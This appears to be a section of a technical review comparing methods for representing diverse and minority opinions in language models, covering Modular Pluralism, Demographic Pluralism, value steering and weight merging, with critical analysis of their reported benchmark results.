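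The gain over the strongest rival was largest on questions about party members, at 12.8% compared with 8.9% overall, as one would expect from a pool built on political media. On race, Llama 2 13B did slightly worse with the system (46.6%) than with the diversity prompt (47.5%). The published figures average over all the groups within each category, so a rise for one religion could hide a drop for another. The scoring also uses only each group's top answer, so it doesn't measure whether the system kept minority views within a group.

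### Matching the spread of answers

MoralChoice is a set of moral dilemmas with two possible actions. The target was a probability of 1 for the better action when one was clearly better, and an even split when the dilemma was ambiguous. Assistant versions tended to give the better action a high probability in clear cases, but they also favoured one action far too strongly in ambiguous ones. Versions without assistant training showed the opposite pattern. The combined system moved both towards the middle, and its overall Jensen–Shannon distance from the targets was on average 16.1% lower than the strongest rival's.

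The improvement on ambiguous dilemmas was modest in absolute terms. Gemma's distance from the even split fell from 0.459 to 0.354. If the team used natural logarithms, a model that always picked the same action would score about 0.46, and a score of 0.354 corresponds to a split of about 93 to 7, so the minority action had only barely reappeared. The target is also flawed, because the dataset's designers chose the even split instead of basing it on a survey. If 70% of people favour one action in an ambiguous case, a system that matched their 70/30 split would score worse than one that chose each action half the time.

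GlobalOpinionQA contains survey questions and the answers people gave in different countries, with 28,763 country-question pairs. The main model had to answer as someone from the given country. The team reported that the distance between the model's answers and the survey answers fell by 14.9% on average. Among the seven countries listed, the improvement was largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%). Both figures are averages over four versions of the main model, and the results for individual versions vary much more for Nigeria than for the United States.

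| Distance to survey answers | US, plain | US, combined | Nigeria, plain | Nigeria, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, before assistant training | 0.283 | 0.217 | 0.274 | 0.296 |
| Llama 2 13B, assistant | 0.294 | 0.228 | 0.324 | 0.311 |
| ChatGPT, before assistant training | 0.329 | 0.237 | 0.322 | 0.266 |
| ChatGPT, assistant | 0.408 | 0.288 | 0.423 | 0.321 |

In one of the four cases, the combined system was 8% further from Nigerian opinion than the plain model. On average, the plain models were about equally far from opinion in both countries, at 0.329 for the United States and 0.336 for Nigeria. Adding the six community models reduced these distances to 0.243 and 0.299. Both countries gained, but the gap between them grew from 0.007 to 0.056 because the pool contained American media and nothing Nigerian. An improvement in the overall average is therefore weak evidence of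 improvement for a group that no component represents.

A lower distance could also come from a general flattening of the answers, since an average of six distributions is usually less extreme than any one of them. The team checked for this using entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when a model always gives the same answer. On OpinionQA, the system raised the entropy of ChatGPT's assistant version from 0.40 to 0.71, a little under half of the way to the 1.07 of the version without assistant training. For the version without assistant training, entropy barely changed (1.07 to 1.06), while its distance on GlobalOpinionQA fell from 0.360 to 0.274. Flattening can't easily explain that improvement, though it may explain part of the assistant version's. A control that raised the temperature of the plain model would have shown how much. The benefit also depends on the main model. Wu, Chen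 and colleagues (2026) reran the system in *Demographic Pluralism* and found it slightly worse than plain prompting with Mistral-7B, but better with three other models.

### Which comments reached the answer

The most direct evidence of what happens to a view inside the system comes from a check of the Overton answers. The team used an entailment model to test whether each community model's comment implied at least one sentence of the final answer, and whether each sentence of the answer followed from at least one comment. On average, 51.2% of the comments implied a sentence of the answer. Of the sentences in the answers, 33.8% followed from no comment, so the main model had supplied them.

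Comments from the Reddit models were used more often than those from the news models, at 57.7% against 44.7%. The team suggested that views on social media are more unusual and therefore stand out, but it didn't test this. Comments from the left, centre and right were used about equally often. Llama 3 8B used fewer comments from the right, but the difference was not statistically significant. Stronger main models used more of the comments and added more sentences of their own.

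The test is lenient because a comment of several hundred words counts as reflected if a single sentence survives, even if that sentence is only a remark that the issue is complicated. It may also be too strict, since a main model can merge points from two comments into a sentence that neither implies alone. So 51.2% is a rough measure of influence and doesn't show how much of each view the main model kept.

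The team did not report which views were in the lost half, but some can be seen in its second printed example, about shutting down 4chan, an anonymous message board known for hateful posts. The final answer kept one comment's warning that a shutdown would push users to more hidden places. It left out a second comment, which held that the relevant authorities should decide by established legal procedures, and a third, which suggested that online communities could act themselves. In the injured-animal example, the final answer included the objection that all living creatures have a right to live, but the team noted that this came from the main model. Its presence is therefore not evidence that the system preserved anyone's dissent.

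Losing half the comments hurts minority views more, even if the system isn't biased against them. Suppose each comment has a 51.2% chance of getting through, regardless of its content and of what happens to the others. A view that appears in one comment then has a 51% chance of reaching the answer, while a view that appears in three has an 88% chance. A real summariser is likely to widen this difference, because it will tend to notice points that several comments repeat. Left and right lost about the same share of comments, but rare views could still have been lost more often, since they may come from any part of the pool. To find out, the team would have had to record how many comments held each view and whether that view reached the answer.

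### Adding a missing community

The team argued that underrepresentation is easy to repair in a modular system because engineers can add a component without retraining the others. To test this, the team trained one new model for each continent on CultureBank, a collection of cultural knowledge from online communities.

With ChatGPT, replacing the political models with the cultural ones made three of the four comparable results worse, including the distance on GlobalOpinionQA, which rose from 0.316 to 0.322. Combining both pools improved all four. The distance fell to 0.300, value coverage rose from 29.0% to 37.8%, and accuracy on the three-option steering task rose from 73.0% to 78.3%. On OpinionQA, whose respondents are American, the cultural models made results worse. The corresponding figures for Llama 2 13B are unreliable because the row for its political pool is identical to the row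 that the paper gives elsewhere for Llama 2 7B. The mixed pool was also larger, and no run added the same number of extra American models instead, so its size may account for some of the improvement.

In the second experiment, the team added either the Asian or the African model to the six political models. Distances fell by an average of 5.2% for Japan and India with the Asian model, and by 6.7% for Nigeria and Kenya with the African one, while results for other countries stayed about the same. This is the study's best evidence that a missing group benefits when a model for it is added.

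The gains are small partly because the new model was one of seven. If all seven were weighted equally, it had only a seventh of the weight, however good it was. If its comments had led the main model to reproduce the survey answers perfectly, the squared distance would have fallen by at least a seventh, and the distance itself by at least 7.4%. The measured gains are fairly close to that minimum. Dropping American models for questions about Nigeria, or giving them less weight, might have helped more. A single model for all of Africa also leaves out the differences between Nigerians and Kenyans, and those within Nigeria, so a minority in either country could have become less well represented while the national distance fell.

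### The authors' own cautions

The researchers acknowledged that they had considered only communities defined by political perspective or culture. They expected that text from other communities would be hard to collect on a large scale, and that people who belong to several communities would bring new difficulties. They also wanted tests closer to real use, possibly with human participants. Nobody asked members of the represented communities whether they recognised their views in the answers, which matters a great deal for minorities.

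*Modular Pluralism* makes it easy to add a community, and its ethics statement addresses the risk that a hateful fringe group might want representation too, or that someone might train a component on hateful posts. The team argued that whoever runs such a system should make sure no component has been built for malicious purposes, and warned that a badly balanced pool could reinforce stereotypes. The combination rule doesn't guard against this because it weights every component equally. If a forum of a few hundred extremists were added to the six default models, it would get the same seventh of the pool as all of Africa. Someone therefore has to decide which communities to admit. Feng, Park and colleagues had already made part of that decision for the default models in 2023, when they ran a hate-speech classifier over the training texts and removed whatever it flagged.

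## Have later systems reproduced more of the spread of opinion?

Modular Pluralism brought a model's answers closer to survey results, but it needed six separately trained community models. Later teams have tried to get the same variety out of a single model. In September 2026 Wu and colleagues tested one such system, Demographic Pluralism, and reran Modular Pluralism alongside it. They used the same 28,763 country-question pairs as the 2024 study, which cover 2,088 survey questions and 131 countries.

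### One model answering as many people

Demographic Pluralism involves no training and uses survey answers only for scoring. For each question and country, a language model chooses which of education, religion and ethnicity matter to the question. Age and gender are always included. The system takes each category's share of the country's population from public statistics. It then lists every combination of categories and estimates each combination's share by multiplying the separate shares, as if traits such as religion and education were unrelated. It drops combinations with a share of zero, asks the language model to remove those that seem unlikely to exist, and rescales the rest to sum to one. About a third of the combinations remain, with a median of 16 groups for each pairing of question and country.

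Mistral-7B next writes a short biography of a typical member of each group and one to three brief opinions that person might hold on the question. An answering model reads the biography with one opinion at a time and gives a probability to each survey option. The system takes an unweighted average of these probabilities within each group, then combines the group averages by linear pooling.

The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance to the survey answers, computed with natural logarithms. The last two columns come from ablations, which are reruns with one part of the system removed.

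| Answering model | Plain prompt | Modular Pluralism | Full new system | One opinion per group | Several opinions, no groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.287 | 0.306 | 0.302 |
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.267 | 0.340 | 0.311 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.268 | 0.385 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.276 | 0.396 | 0.315 |

Including a separate set of health questions, the new system's distance was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than Modular Pluralism's, but the true margin may be smaller. For another comparison, Wu and colleagues scored the systems on a random 57% of the questions. On that sample, Modular Pluralism's distance with Qwen2.5-7B was 0.308 instead of 0.355, while the plain prompt's score hardly changed. The new system's distance was then only 4% to 14% lower than Modular Pluralism's. Random sampling shouldn't change one method's score so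 much while barely changing another's, and the cause isn't clear.

In the ablations, three of the four models did worse than Modular Pluralism when the system used a single opinion per group. This approach fails because it invents one typical person for each demographic group, treating all Muslim women under 65, for example, as having the same view. Asking for several opinions from the country without any demographic groups beat Modular Pluralism with all four models and achieved between a third and two thirds of the full improvement. On health questions, the choice of categories mattered most. Using all five categories for every question raised Qwen3-14B's distance from 0.239 to 0.350. Mistral-7B was an exception on these questions and did best with one opinion per group.

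Using a larger model to write the biographies and opinions didn't help. Qwen3-32B wrote richer and more varied text than Mistral-7B, but the distance with Qwen2.5-7B answering rose from 0.268 to 0.279, and from 0.255 to 0.310 on health questions. One printed example suggests a reason, which is that more varied wording can hide a narrower range of answers. For a university-educated Argentine man asked about air pollution, Mistral-7B wrote one opinion that called it a very big problem, one that called it moderate and one that dismissed it. All three of Qwen3-32B's opinions were moderate or dismissive.

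The filter for unlikely combinations can remove real minorities, as Wu and colleagues warn in their ethics statement. They list all 29 groups for a Belgian question about Germany's influence in the European Union. None contains Muslims over 64 or Muslims with a higher education, although the multiplied shares gave working-age Muslim men and women with higher education about 1% of the population each. Those same shares imply that Muslims make up about 5.9% of Belgians, but after the filter and the rescaling they make up 2.5%.

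### Majority-default collapse

Wu and colleagues use the term "majority-default collapse" for a model putting most of its probability on one answer when many people in the survey chose others. To measure it, they classed a country-question pair as pluralistic if no answer had more than 60% of the responses. By this definition, 56.8% of the pairs were pluralistic. The share was 46.3% with a threshold of 55% and 66.0% with a threshold of 65%.

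With Mistral-7B, the distance on the pluralistic pairs (lower is better) was 0.30 for the plain prompt, 0.32 for Modular Pluralism and 0.26 for the new system. On the other pairs, the distances were 0.35, 0.34 and 0.32, in the same order. Modular Pluralism therefore did slightly worse than a plain prompt where opinion was split, which is where a pool of differing models ought to help most.

An example of how this happens is a question from Pakistan about whether protecting the environment should come first even at some cost to growth and jobs.

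| | Completely agree | Mostly agree | Mostly disagree | Completely disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 30% | 30% | 23% | 16% |
| Plain prompt | 26% | 52% | 12% | 10% |
| Modular Pluralism | 24% | 50% | 9% | 17% |
| Full new system | 28% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Five of the six community models wrote comments in favour of the environment. The sixth, trained on right-leaning Reddit, wrote that it was an AI language model without a country of origin. Modular Pluralism's 17% for complete disagreement looks accurate, but no component produced an argument for that answer. Nearly half of the 17% arose because the answering model gave a 44% probability of complete disagreement to a comment whose stated answer was "completely agree". In the new system, the people who disagreed had reasons, such as unemployment and the need for new jobs.

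Wu and colleagues check the minority answers separately with a measure called TailJSD. They remove the most common survey answer, rescale the rest to sum to one in both the survey and the model's output, and compute the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two. On the pluralistic pairs, the new system came closest to the survey, with a TailJSD of 0.24, compared with 0.27 for the plain prompt and 0.30 for Modular Pluralism. This means that it did more than spread its probability evenly over the less popular options.

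But TailJSD ignores the total probability of the minority answers. Suppose a system answered the doctor's question with patient-first 90% of the time, family-first 5.65% and hospital policy 4.35%, instead of the population's 56.3%, 24.7% and 19%. Family-first would have lost more than three quarters of its share, but TailJSD would be zero because the ratio between the two minority answers is unchanged. TailJSD is also always zero on questions with two options. The overall distance does reflect the loss, at 0.28. The new system's average distance in the first table is about the same, so an average error of this size can hide the loss of most of the support for a view held by a quarter of people.

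### Are the right people holding the minority views?

Errors in different groups can cancel out in a national total, so Wu and colleagues also compared the groups with the answers of individual respondents in two large international surveys, from the Pew Research Center and the World Values Survey. They matched respondents to the system's groups by age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity. They could do this for 724,395 of the 917,876 groups, and the rest were in 17 countries without public data.

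With Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance was 0.267 for groups and 0.211 for countries. Cutting the system down to one opinion per group raised these to 0.381 and 0.314. The improvement therefore appears at the group level and isn't only an effect of averaging. Part of the remaining error may be noise, since some groups must have few respondents. The check leaves out Modular Pluralism and the plain prompt, so it can't show whether the new system misplaces fewer views than they do. It also doesn't separate small groups from large ones.

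Wu and colleagues also compared ways of weighting the groups. Equal weights gave the lowest distance on the full set of questions with all four models, but beat population weights by at most about 0.008. In the Belgian example, equal weighting would raise the Muslim share of the pool from 2.5% to 13.8%, and a group with 0.015% of the population would count as much as one with 11%. A third method, meant to favour small groups, scored almost the same as equal weighting because its weights are nearly equal. In Belgium it would give the largest group 3.2% and the smallest 3.6%.

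Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the model makes larger errors for groups with larger weights, so population weights amplify its mistakes. In poorer countries, the third of groups with the highest weights had 13.8% more error than the third with the lowest. The link between weight and error is weak, with a rank correlation of 0.059 in those countries and practically none in rich ones, although it was somewhat stronger on health questions. The test also compared each group's predicted answers with the opinion of the whole country, so a group's real disagreement with the rest of the country counts as error even if the model represents the group perfectly. They say that they don't know why the errors differ and that equal weighting isn't a universal rule. Finding which weights correct for a model's mistakes doesn't determine how much weight a minority should have.

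### Health questions

*VITAL* had already challenged Modular Pluralism in February 2025, with a benchmark of 13,601 health situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions on topics such as vaccination, organ donation and end-of-life care. A language model picked the items from existing datasets, and human annotators agreed that about 80% of a sample concerned health. The study tested eight main models, with and without assistant training, and reused the community models from 2024.

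With all eight assistant versions, the diversity prompt covered more values than the community models did. ChatGPT covered 32.2% of the listed values with that prompt, 26.7% with a plain prompt and 18.1% with the six comments from the community models. Part of the gap comes from length, since ChatGPT's answers averaged 11.6 sentences with the diversity prompt and 5.2 with the comments, and longer answers have more chances to cover a listed value. Human annotators rated Modular Pluralism more favorably than the automatic judge did, but it still had no clear advantage over the other methods.

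The team then found that the six comments together covered 47.8% of the values before they were summarised, while the finished answers of the assistant versions covered between 15% and 25%. Summarising therefore removed about half or more of what the community models had contributed. Some views were missing even before that step. In a case about donating a kidney, none of the six models mentioned personal autonomy or religious belief, though the answer to the diversity prompt raised religion.

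The team also replaced the trained models with an ordinary Mistral-7B that commented in different roles. They wrote 60 health-related roles, such as a community health worker or a patient, and had GPT-4o choose six for each situation. Comments from the six roles covered 44.2% of the values, close to the trained models' 47.8%, and ten roles covered 49.4%, so the trained models added little coverage beyond what role descriptions could supply.

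Prompting also gave mostly better results for steering. When ChatGPT judged whether a given value supports a situation, it was right 69.8% of the time with a prompt that asked for the value and 47.0% of the time with the community models. Modular Pluralism did better on the spread of opinion. Among assistant versions, it had the lowest distance in 10 of 16 comparisons, and on poll questions it reduced ChatGPT's distance from 0.374 to 0.274.

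In 14 of the 16 comparisons, the main model without assistant training, answering by itself, was closer to the target than the assistant version with six community models. Half of the comparisons use the moral dilemmas, whose targets are artificial, and a model without assistant training is poorly suited to giving advice. Still, much of the combination's gain on this target came from restoring a spread that assistant training had removed.

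### Steering by values and by roles

A model can also produce varied comments if an engineer changes its internal state while it writes. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, do this with 31 values drawn from psychology, moral philosophy and studies of culture, including benevolence, tradition, karma and ubuntu. For each value, a model writes pairs of texts that describe the same scenario, one expressing the value and one opposing it. The difference in the internal activations (the numbers that the model computes in its layers as it reads) gives a direction v for that value. While the model writes, the system adds the direction to its activations,

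h′ = h + λv

where h is the activation at one position in the text and λ sets the strength. An entailment model first picks the six values most relevant to the question, and the steered model, a Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B, writes one comment for each. A main model then uses the comments much as in Modular Pluralism.

Zheng and colleagues compared this with the community models and with a role-based system for healthcare from *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), which has one model answer in several personas and combines the responses. On the health benchmark's poll questions, the role-based system did better than Modular Pluralism with all seven main models. With ChatGPT, for example, its distance was 0.231, against 0.274 for Modular Pluralism. On the moral dilemmas, it did worse with all seven.

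| Values covered in one answer | Plain | Diversity prompt | Modular Pluralism | Role-based | Value steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4% | 33.0% | 14.8% | 22.3% | 35.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6% | 40.6% | 22.2% | 30.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4% | 34.4% | 22.3% | 44.3% | 36.5% |

Zheng and colleagues took their comparison figures from earlier papers and left out the diversity prompt. The figures for that prompt here come from the *VITAL* team. With it included, steering's lead over the best simple method in these rows falls to two or three points. Even that lead is uncertain, because Zheng and colleagues name one entailment model for scoring in their main text and a different one in an appendix, and the 2024 study found that changing the entailment model could nearly double a score.

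Some values on the list are rarely selected in practice. For answers that should cover many views, "harmfulness" was among the six chosen values in 66% of cases, spirituality in 2.5%, and ubuntu and face in fewer than 1%. The rarely chosen values may seldom be relevant, but the entailment model alone determines relevance. Steering with different values also doesn't guarantee different opinions. In an example about wearing a mask to protect others, all six steered comments supported wearing one, each for a different reason.

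Coverage can also rise while the system still decides against the dissenting side. Asked about masks in a pandemic, the steered system mentioned autonomy but concluded that mandates are permissible and that the collective benefit "far outweighs" the inconvenience. Asked about removing a tumour, the role-based system listed a "radical libertarian" and a "Sacred Vitalist" perspective among others, with no evidence that patients hold these views or of how many do. Zheng and colleagues' human evaluation had two judges, both authors of the paper. The three health papers also share two authors, Anudeex Shetty and Usman Naseem, so independent replication would be useful.

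### What separate training still adds

In Wu and colleagues' comparison, several opinions from a single model not trained for the purpose matched surveys better than six specialised models did, and the role experiment on health questions supports the same conclusion. Both tests used community models trained on American news and Reddit, so they are good evidence against those particular models. A model trained on the writing of Belgian Muslims might contribute something that Mistral-7B can't produce, since a persona written by a general model can only contain what that model already associates with the label.

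Training clearly does better in one case. Wu and colleagues reran a method from *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model directly on the share of people who gave each survey answer. They trained the model on 730 questions and tested it on 1,191 new ones.

| Distance on new questions | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
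|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.305 | 0.316 | 0.308 | 0.315 |
| Many perspectives, no training | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |
| Trained on survey proportions | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |

Survey training's 0.217 on Mistral-7B is by far the best result in the table. Its 0.539 on Qwen2.5-7B is much worse than no training, which looks more like a failed training run than a limit of the method. Wu and colleagues used the same five passes through the data for every model, and tuning the settings for each model might have prevented some of the poor results. On these results, survey training seems to be the strongest approach when it works, but also the least dependable.

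This result favours better training data more than combining models, since each base model had one adapter trained on all the countries together. Such training also requires surveys of the population in question, which small minorities often lack. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) takes a middle course by keeping the model fixed and using the same data only to fit weights for a pool of simulated people in each country. In Wu and colleagues' test on 19 countries, it came closer to the surveys than the method of Cao, Liu and colleagues with three of the four models, but did far worse with Mistral-7B (a distance of 0.360 against 0.215). The many-perspectives system came closer than *Prompts to Proxies* with all four.

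Prompting for many perspectives avoids the training but is still slow to run. On one processor, Demographic Pluralism took 61,884 seconds to answer the full set of questions, compared with 59,856 for Modular Pluralism and 854 for the plain prompt. Wu and colleagues suggest keeping only the perspectives with the largest population shares, and found that as few as five still beat Modular Pluralism in most settings. In the Belgian example, those five would include no Muslims. A faster system could therefore keep its good average score while dropping the smallest groups first.

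None of these comparisons included a frontier model of 2026. The largest answering model in Wu and colleagues' test had about 15 billion parameters, and the health studies stopped at Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5. Within that range, larger models were not clearly better. The smallest model, Phi-3.5, had the lowest distance of the four under the full system, and *VITAL* also found no gain from larger models. A much more capable model might write better opinions for people unlike its typical user, but the moderate opinions Qwen3-32B wrote for Argentines are a reason to test that before relying on it.

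## What happens when the models are merged into one?

Weight merging averages the component models' parameters beforehand into a single model of ordinary size, which avoids the many runs per answer that slow down the systems described so far. There are then no separate comments or probabilities to count, so the effect of averaging on a minority view is visible only in the merged model's answers.

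### The base model plus a weighted sum of changes

Let θ₀ be the parameters of the base model and θ_k the parameters of component k after its own training. The component's change is Δ_k = θ_k − θ₀, and the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + Σ w_k · Δ_k

If the weights w_k sum to one, the merged model's parameters are the weighted average of the components' parameters. The components must have the same architecture, and in practice they must also start from the same base model.

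With LoRA adapters, each layer's change is a product of two thin matrices, B_k · A_k, times a constant. An engineer can average either the products or the matrices, with different results. For example, if two adapters are identical except that every number has the opposite sign, the minus signs cancel in the product and both adapters make the same change. Averaging the products keeps that change, but averaging the matrices gives zero. Real adapters rarely differ in exactly this way, but averaging the matrices always adds cross terms that no component learned.

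### The link to logarithmic pooling

A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling. Write z_k(x) for component k's logit for word x. If training moved the parameters only a little, the logit moved roughly in proportion, so

z_k(x) ≈ z₀(x) + g(x) · Δ_k

where g(x) records how the logit responds to a small shift in each parameter. Putting the merged parameters into the same formula, with weights that sum to one, gives

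z(x) ≈ Σ w_k · z_k(x)

The merged model's logits are approximately the weighted average of the component models' logits. Its probability for each next word is therefore roughly proportional to the product of the components' probabilities for that word, each raised to the power of that model's weight in the average. This is called logarithmic pooling.

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that averaging two models' weights approximates averaging their predictions, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between the weights. The argument covers any smooth output, so for very small changes it would justify linear pooling just as well as logarithmic pooling, because the two give nearly the same result. For larger changes, logarithmic pooling is the better approximation because the last layer computes logits by multiplying a matrix by the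 activations. If training changed only that matrix, merging would be exactly logarithmic pooling. Training usually changes earlier layers too, in which case the match is only approximate.

For the doctor's question, merging should therefore give roughly the same result as the logarithmic pool. The family-first view would lose about two thirds of its share at weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and hospital policy would get the largest share at equal weights.

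Fixed weights also weaken values that nobody disputes. Suppose only the minority's training texts discuss mourning customs. On a question about these customs with two possible answers, the base model chooses each half the time, as does the majority component after training, while the minority component gives its community's answer 90% of the time. The merged model would give that answer 66% of the time if the minority component had a weight of 0.3, and only 55% of the time if it were one of ten equally weighted components. Linear pooling would do no better here.

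Merging allows a remedy that pooling doesn't, because the weights needn't sum to one. With a weight of 1 for each component, the merged model would give the mourning answer at full strength. But no single set of weights suits both questions. On the doctor's question, if the base model has no preference among the three answers, weights of 1 are equivalent to multiplicative pooling, which gave hospital policy 69%.

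The approximation fails when training has moved the components far apart. It also fails when they don't share a starting point, because two networks trained from scratch can store the same skill in different places. In either case, the merged model may not resemble either pool or even write sensible text. Rame and colleagues found the approximation fairly robust in their tests. Merging still worked after they doubled the length of training on news summaries and image captions. In one captioning test, averaging the predictions did better than averaging the weights, though it took twice the computation to run.

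### Rewarded soups

Rame and colleagues train one model for each reward, all from the same starting point, and then try different weights for mixing them. Each user gets the mixture that scores best on that user's reward.

Their text experiments used LLaMA-7B with LoRA adapters. For summaries, one reward was for completeness and the other for factual accuracy. They compared the merged models with models trained directly on weighted averages of the two rewards. On news articles, the merged models scored slightly worse, at 0.367 against 0.340 on a measure where lower is better. On Reddit posts, they scored slightly better, at 1.176 against 1.186. They also merged four assistant models, but all four rewards judged whether an answer was adequate, so there was little conflict between them.

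Logarithmic pooling, in the ideal case, gives the same result as training on a weighted average of the rewards, as shown earlier. Rewarded soups therefore succeeds when it reaches the compromise. This is sensible for summaries, since almost everyone wants one that is both complete and accurate. For the two communities in the hospital, however, the method works best when neither gets its own answer.

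Rame and colleagues' condition for a successful merge has the same limitation. On every reward, the merged model must score at least as well as the weighted average of its components' scores. Suppose each community values its own answer at 1, hospital policy at 0.6 and the other community's answer at 0. With equal weights, choosing a component at random gives each community an average of 0.52, and the logarithmic pool gives 0.55. The pool passes the test, but it gives each community's own answer only 24% of the time, compared with 41% under random choice. A merged model can therefore score higher on every reward and still blend the communities' values.

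The paper acknowledges that its method is likely to do worse when rewards are "fully antagonist". Opposed rewards push the weights further apart, and the theoretical limit on the gap between the merged model and the best possible one widens as the rewards diverge. The image experiments supported this. When one captioning reward conflicted with the others, training on the averaged reward beat merging. Adding a reward that was inversely correlated with image quality also made results worse.

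The method can still meet the steerable target if the weights are chosen for each user, as intended. A relative who wants family-first advice would put all the weight on the minority model and get that model back unchanged. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) likewise trained models on separate rewards and merged them afterwards to suit a user's mix of preferences. The minority view is at risk when one merged model with one set of weights serves everybody.

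### Merging opposed aims

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested opposed aims more directly in *Sequential Preference Optimization*. They compared merging with their own method, which trains a model on one value after another while limiting the damage to earlier ones. For these experiments, which used Llama 2, they sharpened the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by adding refusals to the training data, since a refusal is completely harmless but unhelpful.

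They first merged two reward models, which are programs that score responses. One was trained on helpfulness and the other on harmlessness. The table shows how often each gave the higher score to the response labeled as better. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Reward model | Helpfulness test | Harmlessness test |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 67.1% | 37.1% |
| Harmless | 35.4% | 71.0% |
| Equal merge | 51.2% | 48.2% |

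Each specialist model did worse than chance on the other's test, so the two were opposed. The merged model did no better than chance on either test. A merged reward model roughly averages the two models' scores, so opposing scores cancel out.

Merging a helpful language model with a harmless one gave a different result. GPT-4 preferred Lou and colleagues' own model to the merged one on 79.0% of helpfulness questions but only 41.2% of harmlessness questions, so the harmless component had come to dominate. The merged model may even have been less helpful than the harmless component alone, which lost to Lou and colleagues' model on only 66% to 69% of helpfulness questions, depending on the model's size. The main text doesn't give the merging weights, which might explain part of this.

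Lou and colleagues suspect that the harmless model won because refusals follow a simpler pattern than helpful answers. Logarithmic pooling would favour it for the same reason, because a component that is nearly certain of its opening words has extreme logits, which move an average more than the moderate logits of a component that spreads its probability over many good openings. If so, a community's influence on a merged model depends partly on how uniformly its members express themselves, which has little to do with the community's size.

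### Merging neighbours on a dial

Merging works better when the models are already similar. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, trained versions of Alpaca 7B at six settings on a scale from harmlessness to helpfulness. For a setting halfway between two of these, they either merged the two neighbouring models or used the nearest one, and compared both approaches with a model trained directly at that setting.

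On helpfulness, the merged models' scores differed from those of the directly trained models by 1.11 on average, and the nearest models' scores by 1.06. On harmlessness, the differences were 1.18 and 2.32. Merging was therefore closer overall, but it missed the helpfulness score by a wide margin at the setting nearest the helpful end. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The merged neighbours were only a fifth of the dial apart, so their success is little evidence that merging models from its two ends would work.

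The study also measures how opposed two aims are by their conflict rate, the share of response pairs on which they prefer different responses, counting only pairs where both have a preference. In HelpSteer, a human-labelled dataset, helpfulness conflicted with correctness on 2.7% of pairs and with brevity on 77.4%. These rates predicted the outcome of training well. A single model could improve helpfulness and correctness together at every setting, but helpfulness and brevity had to be traded off.

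In UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, helpfulness conflicted with honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following on only 16% to 19% of response pairs. Training still failed to improve both aims in any pairing. Much of the apparent conflict came from long, repetitive answers that received low scores. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated text from the same models with controls on repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. A drop in a reward score after merging could have a similar cause, so it does not necessarily mean that a value has been lost.

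### Keeping the changes apart

If merging damages values because their parameter changes overlap, training could keep those changes separate. In *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train the components one after another, penalizing statistical dependence between each new change and the earlier ones. They then merge the components using mixing weights that each range from 0 to 1 and need not sum to one, and keep the mixtures that no other mixture beats on every value.

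They tested this on Llama 2 7B with helpfulness and harmlessness. Two small reward models scored the answers, and higher is better.

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Merging without either addition | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Freer weights only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Decorrelated training only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both | 1.66 | 0.61 |

Decorrelated training accounted for most of the gain. Freer weights alone also helped, which fits the mourning example, since weights that sum to one shrink every change, even those that nothing opposes. Xu and colleagues also compared two datasets and found that plain merging degraded more on the one with the stronger conflict.

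Decorrelation can't remove a disagreement about the same question. Suppose one direction in the parameters makes "family first" more likely than "patient first", and two communities' changes include opposite steps along it. If the changes are similar enough elsewhere to offset this, their overall correlation is zero, but the two steps still cancel when an engineer merges them. The penalty therefore prevents accidental damage, such as a loss of politeness when a model learns caution, but it doesn't reconcile communities that want different answers.

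The part that the changes have in common can itself be a problem. *Disentangling Consensus and Value-Specific Representations for Controllable Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs* (2026) observes that real value data contain several correlated values at once. Components trained on such data come out very similar, and turning one up can shift the others. Its method, DisAlign, first extracts the structure that the values share, then splits the remainder into parts that an engineer can adjust independently. In tests on three datasets, each with a different framework of values, DisAlign gave more accurate control than existing methods.

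Simple algebra shows why the split matters for minorities. Each change can be written as Δ_k = c + d_k, where c is the average of all the changes and d_k is how component k's change differs from that average. The d_k sum to zero, so merging with equal weights gives the base plus c. This keeps the consensus in full and cancels the parameter differences between components. Unequal weights let some of the d_k through, mostly those of the heavily weighted components. A method that stores c and each d_k separately can add the consensus once, but somebody still has to decide how much of each difference to include.

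### An election at each parameter

*MAPES* (Kim and Lee, 2026) trains four adapters on UltraFeedback, one each for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness, and merges them into a single adapter, so no router chooses between them later. The merge keeps only the largest 20% of each adapter's changes and sets the rest to zero. At each parameter, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the sum, giving more weight to an adapter whose change is in the direction that its own training data favour.

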